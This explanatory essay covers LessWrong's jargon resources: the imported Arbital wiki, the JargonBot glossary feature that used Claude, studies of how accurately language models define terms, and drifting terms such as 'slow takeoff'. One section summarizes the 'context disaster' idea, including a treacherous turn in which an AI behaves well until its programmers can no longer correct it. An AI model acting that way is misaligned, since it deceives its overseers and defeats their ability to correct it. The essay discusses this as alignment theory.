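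The user had suggested ranking pages by (k + 10) × (t + 10), where k is the score from likes and t is the number of tagged posts. "Rationality Quotes" would have scored 10 × 146, or 1,460. A wiki-only page, which has no tagged posts, would have needed more than 136 points from likes to beat it. The formula would therefore have pushed most of Arbital's pages far down the list, and the staff member was probably right to prefer people's judgment of the pages, though at first very few people had judged them. Only administrators could move pages between the categories on the Concepts page.

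LessWrong staff had a similar influence through a reading list. They chose about twenty pages they found engaging and valuable, and ordered them by their own taste and the opinions of paid test readers. A second tier held good pages that were harder or of less general interest. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection.

Each page on the list has a short gloss, which will be the only definition some readers see. The gloss for corrigibility describes an AI that lets its developers correct the problem if they tell it they gave it the wrong values. It also calls this "an unnatural property to build into an agent," which is a claim about how hard corrigibility is to achieve. A researcher could reject that claim and still use the word in the same sense.

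### "Context disaster" and "misgeneralization"

Another gloss on the list translates the old term "context disaster" into a newer one. The Arbital page *Context disaster* uses the term for cases where an advanced AI behaves well while it is weak but not once it is powerful. This would defeat the tempting test of watching an AI while it is weak and letting it become powerful only if it behaves well. The page compares the test to drawing balls from a barrel. The first draws can support a statistical guarantee about later draws from the same barrel, but not about draws from a different one, and a much smarter AI may be like a different barrel.

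This can happen in several ways. In one, the AI's goal stays the same while its options grow. Let U be the AI's measure of success, V the value of the outcome by human standards, and V₀ the value of never running the AI. While the AI is weak, the option that scores highest on U also gives V > V₀, so people are glad they built it. Later the AI has more options, and the one with the highest U gives V < V₀. For example, an AI that tries to produce as many smiles as possible might begin by making people happy, because it has no better method. With advanced nanotechnology, it could fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

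In another case, called a treacherous turn, the AI realizes that its goal differs from what its programmers want, so it behaves well only until they can no longer correct it. Watching it more closely during the early period doesn't help much. Yudkowsky compares this to testing a business partner who might be a con man planning to steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday. Getting the partner to hand over five-dollar bills on Tuesday proves nothing, since an honest person and a con man would both do it.

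According to the LessWrong team's gloss, "current terminology would call this 'misgeneralization.'" In machine learning, that word usually describes a system that learned something in training that makes it behave wrongly in new situations. It fits the example of the smiles fairly well, but it fits a treacherous turn less well, because there the AI was deliberately pretending. The page also describes a case where extra computing power makes an AI's internal models of people so detailed that they become minds, possibly ones that suffer. Few researchers would call that misgeneralization. The gloss helps readers who know only the newer word, but the two terms don't mean quite the same thing.

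In late November 2026, the page itself did not contain the word "misgeneralization", though it still had a footnote from Arbital asking readers to suggest better terminology. Someone who follows a link to "context disaster" from an old post can learn exactly what the author meant, which is a good reason to preserve the text. But without the reading list, they might not realize there is a large newer literature under another name. Adding one sentence or a custom summary would fix this.

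### The wiki since the import

Some readers didn't notice that LessWrong had acquired an alignment encyclopedia. In July 2025, five months after the import, skunnavakkam asked how useful an alignment wiki would be, since there didn't seem to be one. Someone replied with a link to the announcement. skunnavakkam answered that LessWrong's wiki relied too much on sending people to posts, and said it should follow the model of a chess programming wiki.

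Another user in the thread, Garrett Baker, thought that almost every article that didn't come from Arbital "sucks." Baker would search the posts for a good explanation of a concept and ignore the tags. Habryka partly agreed. He thought that the best reference for most concepts is the post that introduced them, and that a wiki page fails if it doesn't link to that post. He considered the basic design sound but admitted that the wiki "has not been our priority for quite a while." He thought somebody could make it the standard reference for the field, mostly by spending time on the content and promoting it well. Promotion is difficult because wiki pages have no natural publication date. The team had got around this in February by also publishing its Arbital reading list as an ordinary post, which received 208 points.

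The wiki doesn't seem to have become a priority later in 2025. LessWrong's fundraising appeal that December listed the year's three biggest coding projects as a rebuilt codebase, better moderation tools and a new front-page feed. The import was not among them, although some of the work on it may have been done in 2024. A lack of readers doesn't explain this, since almost twice as many people visited the site in 2025 as in previous years.

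Editors had asked for features to help them as soon as the new wiki opened. One wanted a prominent list of recent changes so that regular editors could see and encourage each other's work. Another wanted to see which articles a person had contributed to, without a separate line for every small edit.

Little public evidence shows how much people edited the wiki in 2026. Even *Context disaster*, a page on the team's list of recommended reading, seems to have received little attention. It discusses an objection by the philosopher John Danaher, and in late November 2026 it still misspelled his name as "Donaher" in three places. Any user can open a wiki page for editing with a triple click, and the higher bar for Arbital pages would hardly have stopped anyone from correcting a name.

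## How did the automatic glossaries work?

A wiki definition only helps readers who reach it. Authors have to link each term to its page themselves, and many don't bother, so LessWrong users have repeatedly asked for software that adds the links automatically. JargonBot went further by having a language model write new explanations for each post.

### Earlier requests

When JargonBot came out, someone found a comment from sixteen years earlier, around the time the site began, that had asked for something similar. *Automatically link to (wiki) articles that explain jargon terms* (Grumpy Hippo, June 2013) made a more detailed proposal. For example, the first "FAI" in any post (short for "friendly AI," an AI whose goals are good for humanity) would automatically link to the wiki's page on FAI. Alternatively, hovering over the word would show a short definition from the wiki. Members who found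 this annoying could turn it off.

People filling out the feature request form were asked to write a story about a user with a humorous name. Grumpy Hippo wrote about Grouchy Gary, who follows a link to LessWrong from the technology site Hacker News, struggles to understand the words, and dismisses the site as an echo chamber full of strange ideas. After the links are added, his friend Helpful Heather sends him another post, and he happily clicks around. The request is still marked "New" in the archive of LessWrong's old issue tracker.

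Another user proposed a browser script to help writers instead of readers. It would work like a spelling checker, but would recognize jargon and suggest a link or an explanation to insert. Someone on the EA Forum suggested compiling the list of jargon with a program that would count the words in the community's posts, keep the unusually common ones and attach definitions to them.

Jim Babcock, the LessWrong developer who made Rationality Cardinality, also wanted a bot. Unlike Gary, who disliked jargon, Babcock thinks people should use more of it, because a short name makes an idea easier to notice. Hover previews worked only for terms the author had linked. Babcock hoped that readers might one day be able to suggest links, or that LessWrong might get something like the jargon bot on a SpaceX wiki, which scanned for keywords and posted a comment defining them all.

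A program that looks up keywords can explain only terms that somebody has already defined, so it can't explain a term the post introduces. It also doesn't distinguish between senses of a word, so it would link "update" in a sentence about new software to a page about changing one's beliefs. A language model uses the surrounding text, so in principle it can avoid both problems.

### What authors could do

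A team member told the user who had asked for a big dictionary that JargonBot was being developed and would probably be "a game changer." Raymond Arnold (Raemon) announced it around 1 November in *JargonBot Beta Test* (2024).

At first, the site started generating a glossary whenever an author with at least 100 karma saved a draft. It sent the text to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and asked it to find terms that readers might not know, draft an explanation of each, and guess which ones were useful enough to include. Authors could also start the process with a "Generate Terms" button. Generation took 40 to 60 seconds, and Arnold didn't expect to get that below 20.

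By the time an author finished editing a post, a shortlist of entries was ready to review. Authors approved the ones they liked and could rewrite any entry by clicking on it. Terms that the model classed as less useful went into a second list, which authors could open by clicking "show hidden" to recover any good ones. Authors could also change the style of the explanations by editing the prompt, the instructions given to the model. Reloading the page erased these changes, though Arnold thought the team would probably add a library of prompts later.

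By default, readers saw nothing from the glossary unless the post's author approved it. Arnold took seriously the worry that LessWrong would fill up with "AI slop" (low-quality machine-written text) and that readers would learn to ignore any feature that contained it. He worried even more that later models would stop producing slop but might still get things subtly wrong. Author approval meant that someone who knew the subject could check the model's text before readers saw it.

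### What readers saw

Terms with an approved entry appeared in slightly gray type, and the explanation popped up when a reader rested the pointer on the word. Readers could change several of the defaults:

| | By default | If the reader chooses otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Which entries appear | Only those the author has approved | All of them, including those the author never approved |
| Where a term is marked | Only where it first occurs in the post | Everywhere it occurs, with the glossary fixed in place beside the text |
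| How long an explanation stays open | While the pointer is on the word | Until the reader closes it, after a click on the word |

Marking every occurrence helps people who skim a post and start reading in the middle. Each entry also had a label showing whether a person wrote it, the model wrote it, or a person edited the model's version.

The switch for unapproved entries was labeled "Enable AI slop that the author doesn't necessarily endorse." It worked even on posts with no approved entries, where the glossary was otherwise invisible. Arnold wasn't sure it was right to offer the switch, but he feared that authors would approve too few terms for readers with moderate knowledge, and thought it seemed fine to let those readers opt in. Some users objected strongly to having AI-written text on their posts without their consent.

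For a demonstration, Arnold used the opening of a post on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can work out where it is in the universe. Early on, the post says that the "standard model" of ideal agency is Bayesian reinforcement learning, and more specifically AIXI, and that its authors had already challenged this model over "non-realizability." Someone who reads the post without a glossary has to know that:

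- Bayesian reinforcement learning is learning from rewards while keeping track of how probable different environments are;
- AIXI is an idealized agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate;
- non-realizability means that the true environment isn't among the possibilities the agent considers.

The glossary left the sentence unchanged but attached an explanation to "Bayesian reinforcement learning." It described the term as an approach that combines Bayesian inference with reinforcement learning to handle uncertainty in decisions, and added that the post mentions it as part of the standard model, alongside AIXI. One commenter called the explanation "hilariously redundant." It might be a handy reminder for readers who already knew what Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning were, but for anyone else it mostly repeated the phrase and the sentence around it.

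Arnold warned that the definitions might be wrong, and he hadn't yet checked them with Vanessa Kosoy, the researcher he named as the person to ask. He had enabled them only in his announcement, so readers of the original post wouldn't see any until its author chose to show them.

The gray type caused several problems. One reader found that it broke up sentences. In the heading "Curating technical posts," the gray "Curating" looked like a special term that didn't belong with the next two words. Another reader said that on a bright screen the page looked a bit like Swiss cheese. Arnold, however, couldn't tell the gray from the black on his own laptop at full brightness. The team had already argued about how visible the terms should be, with some wanting them to be as visible as links and others content for nobody to notice them. Arnold posted two alternatives that kept the words black and added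 a small circle, as LessWrong does for links, and the second reader was happy with either.

### Explaining too much or too little

If nine out of ten readers know a word, a glossary that marks it distracts those nine, but one that omits it leaves the tenth stuck. Arnold called these mistakes false positives and false negatives. He tuned JargonBot mainly to avoid false positives, and let authors look through the hidden terms to catch false negatives.

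As a result, JargonBot wasn't supposed to explain words like "Bayesian," because long-term readers would find that irritating. But "Bayesian" is the sort of word a newcomer would look up in the jargon list. At launch the feature was therefore better suited to regulars reading outside their own subject than to somebody like Grouchy Gary.

Arnold hoped to solve this by having the site guess which terms each reader needed and let them correct the guess. A newcomer to machine learning might want to know what a ReLU is (a function used in many neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged), while an experienced researcher wouldn't. Arnold also imagined an "explain like I'm 12" button that would combine the author's approved entries into an introduction to the whole subject.

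*Breaking the Curse of Knowledge* (Song, Liu et al., 2025) describes personalized jargon support for online meetings between people from different fields, as an alternative to software that defines the same terms for everyone. Such a tool can explain a word to one participant without bothering the others. JargonBot's first version, by contrast, gave everyone the same entries unless they changed the settings, and the choice of terms depended on the model's and the author's estimates of what readers would know.

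### One second or ten

Some of Arnold's colleagues saw little need for JargonBot because they were already asking chatbots about unfamiliar words while they read. A year earlier, in *ChatGPT*, the programmer Simon Willison had already introduced Dejargonizer, a custom chatbot that guesses the context of a pasted passage and explains each piece of jargon.

Arnold replied that an action that takes five to ten seconds is very different from one that takes a second or less. Asking a chatbot means leaving the post, typing a question and reading the answer. A reader who hovers over a word can get a rough idea of its meaning and return to the sentence almost at once. He thought such quick actions could become part of how a person thinks, while slower ones remain separate tools.

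He admitted that this also made them scarier, since readers have less time to consider where the words came from. He wasn't worried about JargonBot, because it labeled what the model had written, but he was more worried about tools for writers, such as autocomplete, that put words into a person's train of thought.

The argument for speed is convincing for single words. It also explains why the site had to prepare the glossary in advance, because readers wouldn't wait 40 seconds for an explanation to appear under the pointer. But a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, an advantage that Arnold's comparison leaves out. One commenter complained of looking up a scientific term, then a term in its definition, then a term in that definition, and a short pop-up can easily start the same chain.

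### Making technical posts easier to recommend

Another of Arnold's reasons for building JargonBot had more to do with the staff's work than with newcomers. LessWrong's team curates posts by picking good ones and emailing them to about 30,000 people. Easy posts are more likely to be curated because more people read them. When a technical post seemed important, Arnold sometimes made himself work through it so he could write a proper recommendation, but this took him five to ten hours. Some colleagues found it easier, though he thought even they curated fewer technical posts than they might. The team also roughly limited how many hard posts it curated, since most people on the mailing list wouldn't get much out of them.

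A glossary might help with both problems by saving the staff time and making the post readable for more people on the list, though it probably wouldn't have saved much time at first. Arnold wrote that language models were good at explaining simple things but "not very good at thinking about how large concepts fit together," which a person needs to do to explain why a post matters. He thought o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, could nearly do this, and guessed that the tools might be good enough in about six months.

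The project had begun with the goal of explaining equations. Arnold wanted readers to be able to hover over any symbol in a formula, or a larger piece of it, and see what it represented. This was technically harder, so the glossary of words came first. One commenter pointed out that the entry for "ultracontribution," a term in the demonstration post, gave a rough idea of what kind of thing it was but didn't define it. Arnold realized he might be able to have the model include an example equation for terms with a mathematical definition.

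### Private drafts

The team overlooked a flaw in the automatic start. Whenever an eligible author saved a draft, its text went to an outside company's model, even if the author didn't intend to publish it or wanted to show it only to a few others. A commenter asked for this to be optional and gave the example of a draft that might contain "capability-infohazards," ideas that are dangerous to spread because they could help someone build more powerful AI. The author of such a draft might well distrust AI companies especially.

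Arnold agreed that this was reasonable and turned automatic generation off. He added a note to the announcement apologizing for launching the feature without thinking of this case. Authors who wanted a glossary now had to press "Generate Terms."

The button was the right decision, but it removed much of the convenience that was supposed to make the feature work. Asked why the site couldn't wait until a post was public to generate its glossary, Arnold had said that he wanted authors to check the entries before anyone read them, and that he expected very few to return to a post after publishing it. If the shortlist was ready when they were about to publish, reviewing it would be a natural last step. He expected any extra effort to "dramatically reduce" how often authors did this. With the button, authors had to remember that the feature existed, ask for a glossary and wait up to a minute before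 they could start reviewing.

The change also affected readers who turned on unapproved entries. They could see only entries the model had already produced, and without automatic generation many new posts would have none. Staff could fill some of the gaps. During the launch discussion, for example, Arnold generated a glossary for an existing post about bargaining in game theory and asked a critic to judge it.

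### After the launch

Arnold kept working on the feature for at least a few weeks. In *Debugging for Mid Coders* (2025), he recalls building JargonBot with a junior developer and later struggling to fit the definitions into a post's sidebar, which also holds side comments and readers' reactions. The sidebar was much more complicated than he had guessed.

At the end of November 2024, Arnold wrote that the first version wasn't "quite right yet" and that he hoped to fix some of it soon. He still thought that language models would change how people learn a subject. Someone could open an advanced post without first spending weeks on the basics, and have the gaps in their knowledge filled in as they read. He thought this would be especially valuable for AI safety because people needed to learn quickly to contribute in time. In February 2025, a commenter in a debate about AI tools for safety research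 cited JargonBot as marginally helpful to the field and almost certain not to speed up dangerous AI.

Later in 2025, Arnold wrote that he had become less optimistic about building new interfaces for language models because so many other people were already working on them. That November, he listed JargonBot among earlier attempts to help researchers and said that it "notably didn't really work," though he hoped to try again with a different approach.

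He didn't say there what had gone wrong, and LessWrong doesn't seem to have published any usage figures, such as how many authors pressed the button, what share of the entries they approved or how often readers opened them. Without those figures, it's hard to tell whether the explanations weren't good enough, readers preferred their chatbots or too few authors made glossaries. The last is at least what you'd expect from Arnold's own reasoning about extra effort.

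It is also unclear whether the feature still works in LessWrong's new post editor, which the team introduced in 2026. The announcement covers automatic saving, interactive widgets and labeled blocks for text by language models, but it doesn't mention glossaries. Existing posts and drafts stayed on the old editor. Authors who use the new one can share a draft's edit link with an AI assistant, which can then read the draft, comment on it and add text. An assistant could presumably write a glossary this way, but the author would have to share the draft first, and the assistant's text would have to go in a labeled block.

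## Can a definition written by a language model be trusted?

JargonBot's critics had three worries: that its explanations were bad, that nobody took responsibility for them, and that a generic explanation would replace the author's own sense of a word. A better model would help mainly with the first. One of the firmest critics considered the low quality of machine-written text a secondary problem.

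### Two weak entries

The demonstration's entry for "Bayesian reinforcement learning" wasn't obviously false, but it mostly repeated the term. An adequate entry would explain that this kind of learner gives a probability to each environment it might be in, revises these probabilities as it sees the results of its actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For this post, the entry also needs a second sentence explaining that the true environment is assumed to be one of those the learner considers, because the post's authors go on to criticize that assumption.

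The entry for "ultracontribution" had a different fault. Its definition, "a mathematical object representing uncertainty over probability," gives a purpose that many other objects share. For example, someone who doesn't know how biased a coin is can give a probability to each possible bias. That is ordinary Bayesian practice, which the post aims to replace, yet the entry describes it just as well.

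An ultracontribution is a set of "contributions," which are like probability distributions except that the probabilities can add up to less than one. The set doesn't treat any contribution as more likely than another. For example, a Bayesian who doesn't know whether a shop has strawberries assigns it a single probability, such as 60 percent. With an ultracontribution, the same person could keep every probability from 20 to 90 percent without favoring any of them. An entry like this would be longer, but a reader could tell an ultracontribution from an ordinary probability distribution.

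In response to complaints about quality, a member of the LessWrong team said that defining common jargon takes no insight or originality and is closer to using a search engine. The same person, who rejects new users' essays that look like raw model output, accepted that bad glossaries would be important feedback. The argument about common jargon is a good defense of machine-written entries for standard terms like "Bayesian reinforcement learning," even though the model explained that term badly. It doesn't cover "ultracontribution," which few people have written about.

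The other reply was that authors could correct the drafts. Arnold didn't think the drafts were bad even before correction. He found the glossary he had generated for the post on bargaining less clear and lively than he would have liked, but much better than nothing, especially for someone who knew less game theory than he did. He blamed the style on AI companies, whose staff he thought mostly had bad taste in writing. The team had also tried a version of Claude without the usual assistant training. It was better at varying its style but harder to use reliably, so JargonBot ran on ordinary Claude.

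### Everyday words and insiders' words

Models can now define everyday words very well. *Towards Automated Lexicography* (2026) tested them on definitions for a Japanese learner's dictionary. With a single prompt, they scored at least 92.1 out of 100 on four criteria, and were more precise than Wiktionary and better at picking out the right sense of a word. A model also did the scoring, though a professional lexicographer helped build the data set.

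Results for specialized vocabulary are more mixed. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), a review of research on terminologists' work, called model output promising but uneven and cited a test in which several models invented German terms.

The study closest to JargonBot's design is a pilot from the autumn JargonBot launched, *De-jargonizing Science for Journalists with GPT-4* (Nishal, Lee and Diakopoulos, 2024). GPT-4 defined terms that two of the researchers had found difficult in the abstracts of 64 computer science papers. When GPT-4 was given only the abstract, 96.6 percent of its definitions were accurate. The figure was 93.5 percent when it was given passages retrieved from the full paper instead, perhaps because the extra text was distracting. The researchers dropped a third condition, with no context, because GPT-4 did much worse. These scores are high, but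 the two researchers who had found the terms difficult also marked the definitions, so they could have missed subtle mistakes.

Training a model on a specialist field doesn't necessarily help it define that field's terms. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) gave a small general model 1,495 medical terms, each in a passage from a patient's record, and asked it to choose the right definition from five similar ones. It was right 76.1 percent of the time. A version with extra medical training scored 74.1 percent, a difference within the margin of error, and was more often confident when it was wrong. Both models were far smaller than the ones a website would use today, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model trained on LessWrong's archive would write a better glossary.

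New words are even harder to define. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 Korean words that had entered the news since 2020. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 7.49 out of 10 for its definitions when given only the word, and 8.69 when also given an example of its use. The weakest scored 3.50 and 4.41. The models did worse on more recent words, but the decline was smaller when they saw an example. Google's Gemini scored the definitions by comparing them with lexicographers' definitions. A human expert who rescored 250 of them was slightly stricter but mostly agreed about which were better.

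The Korean list leaves out expressions used by only one group and old words with new meanings. On LessWrong, those would be coined terms such as "affective death spiral" and narrowed ones such as "update," so the study doesn't cover the words a LessWrong glossary needs most.

The closest test of whether a language model can define a community's private vocabulary is *IYKYK* (2025), for which de Kock, Talat and colleagues collected slang from the misogynist forum Incels and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They asked Llama 3.3 to define 300 words from each forum under four conditions, and experts marked all 2,400 definitions. For Incels, 44.7 percent of definitions were correct when the model was given only the word and an explanation of in-group language. When it was given instructions and ten posts that used the word, 90.3 percent were correct.

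On Stormfront, ten posts brought the figure to only 73.5 percent, and one post did nearly as well. The researchers thought this was because Stormfront's members use more acronyms and symbols, whose meaning a reader often can't work out from the context. Examples can also mislead. The ten example posts for "apache," a hostile meme on the forum, all happened to be about real helicopters.

### How far this carries over to LessWrong

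LessWrong's coined terms are probably easier than this slang, because their inventors usually wrote a post to explain them, and that post may well be in the models' training data. Current models are also much better than Llama 3.3 or GPT-4. But the 96.6 percent for scientific abstracts is a poor guide to a term that only two or three people have used. An abstract summarizes a paper for people who haven't read it, whereas a LessWrong post may use a coined term once, in passing, for readers who already know it.

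The experiments with examples suggest that it would help to give the model other posts that use the term. LessWrong already has these, filed under wikitags and sorted by relevance. JargonBot sent Claude the author's draft, which would have been enough for a term the draft explained but perhaps not for one it used without explanation. Nishal and colleagues got slightly worse results from a longer text, so a few well-chosen posts would probably work better than everything under the tag. If only one post uses the term, the safest entry is a quotation from that post.

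### Who answers for an entry?

The critic who cared less about quality had no objection to readers asking a chatbot in another window, since they know they are consulting one. But readers may mistake a definition that pops up in an author's text for the author's own, and the critic doubted that a discreet label would prevent this. If the definition is wrong, nobody's reputation suffers, and readers can't ask the pop-up what the definition is based on.

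Arnold answered that the LessWrong team was responsible, and that he was responsible for this feature in particular. The critic accepted this only for the feature as a whole, because the team wasn't vouching for each sentence the model wrote. Another user asked how anyone could hold Arnold accountable. He said users could argue with a small number of people who paid attention and might change their minds, or lose the community's confidence if they didn't. The user replied that this wasn't accountability, since the team could still do whatever it liked.

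The critics were right about individual entries. Arnold could explain why he had launched the feature, but he couldn't have defended the entry on ultracontributions, which he hadn't written and didn't have the expertise to check. A third user suggested that the author is responsible for entries the author approves, and Arnold for the rest. This works better for approved entries, because the author knows the subject and usually reads the comments, so a reader who doubts a definition has somebody to ask. Nobody has checked the unapproved entries. One commenter wanted a button for reporting them as inaccurate, which would at least help remove the worst.

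An author's approval of a generated definition means little unless the author has read it carefully. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, which set out the site's earlier rules, required authors to vouch for everything in a text they had written with a model's help and gave a rough guideline of at least one minute for every 50 words. At that rate, a glossary of twenty 50-word entries would take twenty minutes to review. But in *JargonBot Beta Test*, Arnold hoped that authors would find most of the shortlist worth enabling "without much overhead." An author in a hurry to publish may well approve the whole list after a glance.

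### Mistakes that an expert reads past

Even a careful author may miss a mistake, particularly if it is an omission. An experiment on language models shows how this can happen. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made one faulty copy of each, either by replacing important words with similar but wrong ones or by deleting a phrase. They then asked six set-ups, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whether each definition was correct.

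All six were better at spotting wrong words than missing phrases. For example, the standard defines "standby redundancy" as the use of spare parts that stay switched off until a failure occurs in a primary element. The faulty version left out "in a primary element." GPT-5.2, in its reasoning mode, accepted the faulty version and filled in the missing phrase from background knowledge when explaining why.

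Human experts probably do the same. Someone who already knows what an ultracontribution is can read "uncertainty over probability," supply the rest from memory and click "approve." A newcomer would notice that something was missing but wouldn't know what. Ejaz and colleagues didn't test people, but LessWrong's moderators have seen authors misjudge model-written text similarly. One moderator was surprised at how badly people judge whether they really stand behind such text, and reported that even users with a lot of karma get this wrong too often.

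In the same discussion, a user who dictated posts and had Claude tidy up the transcripts said that Claude hadn't added or dropped any points. They later reread the results, found them "basically useless" and began rewriting everything by hand. The user mostly blamed the dictation, which hadn't been detailed enough to explain complicated ideas, though Claude's tidy prose had apparently made this hard to see.

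A second model could check the entries, but the ones that Ejaz and colleagues tested would have been little help, because they rejected so many correct definitions. Suppose a glossary has 20 entries, of which 18 are sound and two lack an important phrase. At the rates in the study, each checker would on average flag this many:

| Checker | Sound entries flagged (of 18) | Faulty entries flagged (of 2) |
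|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 15.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 12.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

An author who used either version of GPT-5.2 would have to recheck most of the glossary. Opus 4.6 raises fewer false alarms but misses one of the two faults. It often identifies a missing phrase and accepts the definition anyway.

The test was somewhat harsh. The prompt didn't mention the standard, and in most cases where GPT-5.2 with reasoning wrongly rejected a definition, its criticism was coherent but too strict. Newer models may be better judges, and a checker that could read the whole post would have more context.

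Asking a model how sure it is doesn't reliably reveal errors either. *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (2026) tested how well models translate technical terms. The models often stayed highly confident when their main suggestion was partly or completely wrong. Requiring them to justify their answers with documents didn't guarantee better answers.

### The author's own sense of a word

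An accurate definition can still miss what a post's author means by a term. One commenter on the launch announcement was happy with machine-written definitions that authors had checked, but thought definitions written by the authors themselves would be better. An author's wording can convey "the underlying intuition, ontology, or related views," including views it is meant to rule out. For example, a writer who calls a probability "a degree of belief" has taken a side in an old argument about what probabilities are. A generic entry that calls it "a measure of how likely something is" would be easier to read but would leave out the writer's position.

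Nishal and colleagues found a related kind of mistake in GPT-4's definitions. The model misread seven terms both when given the abstract and when given the full text, taking specific names for general concepts. For instance, it explained "CodeContests," a collection of programming problems for testing AI systems, as a kind of event. A LessWrong writer who gives an ordinary phrase a special meaning risks the same misreading, and a reader who doesn't know the special meaning has no reason to doubt the ordinary one.

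Software can avoid this by finding the author's own definition instead of writing a new one. ScholarPhi, a 2021 reading tool cited in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), showed people reading a scientific paper definitions taken from elsewhere in that paper. Language models can now search for such definitions. In *SciDef*, Kučera, Mandl and colleagues (2026) had people check 268 definitions from 75 research papers, then tried to extract them automatically, partly because papers so often define the same concept differently. Their most thorough set-up found at least one match for 86.4 percent of the definitions, but also returned many passages it shouldn't have.

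That would be a nuisance in a database, but in a glossary editor, authors can quickly pick the right sentence from several of their own, without wondering whether a paraphrase has changed the meaning. The method fails when the author never defined the term, which is common with jargon.

### What LessWrong's 2026 policy means for glossaries

In 2026 LessWrong tightened its rules on machine-written text. Under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, text counts as a model's output if a model wrote it, even if a person later edited it, or if a model substantially revised a person's draft. Authors must put all such text in a block that shows the model's name. Light editing by a model is exempt, and so are facts and arguments that an author found with a model's help, as long as the author doesn't use the model's wording. Software scans every new post, including those by established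 users, and rejects any that look too much like unlabeled model output.

The announcement bases this on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay by the user TsviBT. TsviBT argues that people who assert something promise that it is true, that they are using words roughly as the listener does, that they have good reasons for it and that they will answer questions about it. Listeners remember who turned out to be reliable. Nobody has made these promises about a model's text, so people who publish it as their own mislead readers about their own views. The moderators rely on the weaker claim that a model's words aren't the testimony of the person who publishes them, whether or not a model can give testimony.

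TsviBT also argues that people shouldn't post a model's text if it contains something surprising that they haven't investigated. If they have investigated it, TsviBT says, they could write something better themselves, and if the text contains nothing surprising, TsviBT asks why they would post it. A glossary entry shouldn't surprise its author, but there is still good reason to post it, because it can inform readers who don't know the term.

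A commenter on the essay objected that many kinds of text should be judged by how well they match the world, regardless of who or what wrote them. This applies to an entry for "ReLU," which anyone can check in a textbook, but not to an entry on what a particular author means by "Bayesian," which only that author can confirm. The argument about testimony is therefore much stronger for terms that an author uses in a special way than for standard ones.

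The policy doesn't mention glossaries, but taken literally, it would count a JargonBot entry as a model's output even after the author had approved and rewritten it. JargonBot's entries already had labels of this kind, so a new version could probably meet the requirement easily.

Readers may not notice the labels. The announcement demonstrated the new system with a block written by Claude, set in a different font with the model's name at the top. One commenter at first thought Claude had written only the paragraph beside the name, and reported that several others had also found the font change a poor signal. JargonBot's critic had predicted this sort of confusion in 2024, and a pop-up has even less room for a clear label.

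The moderators applied the rules less strictly than they were written. Neel Nanda, a prominent AI researcher, dictates his posts, has Gemini write them up in his style and then edits the result. He asked whether he would have to put whole posts in a block. The moderators told him that the posts he had linked, which their detector had scored at zero, were fine. One moderator said what mattered was that Nanda could answer if someone asked why he was so confident of a claim. Habryka added that other authors who stood behind a heavily edited text could ask the team for permission to leave out the block.

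The same test would work for a glossary. Authors could approve an entry only if they would be happy to answer a reader's questions about it. Most people who use the word "ReLU" could read its entry and decide in a few seconds. If the whole argument depends on a word, checking that its entry is exactly right may take as long as writing one, in which case the author might as well write it.

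## Do the terms keep one meaning?

A correct definition can go out of date when people start using the word for something else. LessWrong users have complained about this for years. The two highest-scoring posts under the site's tag for terminology and jargon argue that the standard AI safety terms "slow takeoff" and "alignment," respectively, mislead people.

### How a definition comes loose

In a 2017 discussion on LessWrong, one user took examples from arguments about social justice. "Gaslighting" once meant manipulating people until they doubted their own memory or sanity, but many people now use it for ordinary lying. "Demisexual" describes someone who feels sexual attraction only to people they are already close to, though it sounds as if it means "somewhat sexual." The user thought the problem came partly from confusing names and partly from beginners learning words from other beginners,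 whose misunderstandings build on each other until even an expert can't use a word without confusing people.

Other users pointed out that people sometimes have a motive for stretching a word. Once everyone agrees that gaslighting is bad, someone who dislikes a different behavior can call it gaslighting instead of showing that it's bad. People can stretch words of praise in the same way.

Readers also skip definitions. If they think they know a word, they have no reason to click a link that explains it. A definition in the text may not help much either. If a post defines "chair" to mean "table," most readers will still be puzzled a page later by an instruction to put the food on the chair.

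Geologists don't seem to have this trouble. "Shale" and "tufa" (a porous kind of limestone) mean what they meant decades ago. A participant in the same discussion suggested three reasons, without knowing which mattered most. Hardly anyone has a stake in what counts as shale. Geologists learn their terms in courses and use them mostly with other trained geologists. And they can settle a dispute by examining the rock, since every term ultimately refers to an arrangement of matter.

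LessWrong has few of these advantages. Many members taught themselves the vocabulary by reading posts, and a word like "alignment" depends on what people value, which no one can examine in a laboratory. AI also changes while people are studying it, and they tend to give a new behavior the name of the old one it most resembles.

Still, some of the site's terms seem stable. One user had never heard anyone misuse "epistemic rationality" and "instrumental rationality." That may be because the terms come as a pair, so each reminds people what the other excludes.

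### "Slow takeoff"

In discussions of AI, a takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than twenty years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring much faster growth than today's.

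Christiano's definition specifies the order of events but not their dates. But Raymond Arnold, the developer of JargonBot, long assumed that a slow takeoff meant one that took more calendar time. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), Arnold argued that it would more likely take less. If AI improves smoothly, people can use each generation to help build the next, whereas in a sudden takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on Scott Alexander's blog, similarly noted that if you draw both takeoffs on the same graph, the "slow" curve is higher at every point.

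Some readers had no problem with the word "slow." One commenter replied that "fast" describes how steep a curve is, so it makes sense to call a gradual climb slow. Another had to reread the post before guessing that Arnold was using "slow" to mean "far away." Even these regulars on the site disagreed about whether "slow" referred to the slope, the duration or the date.

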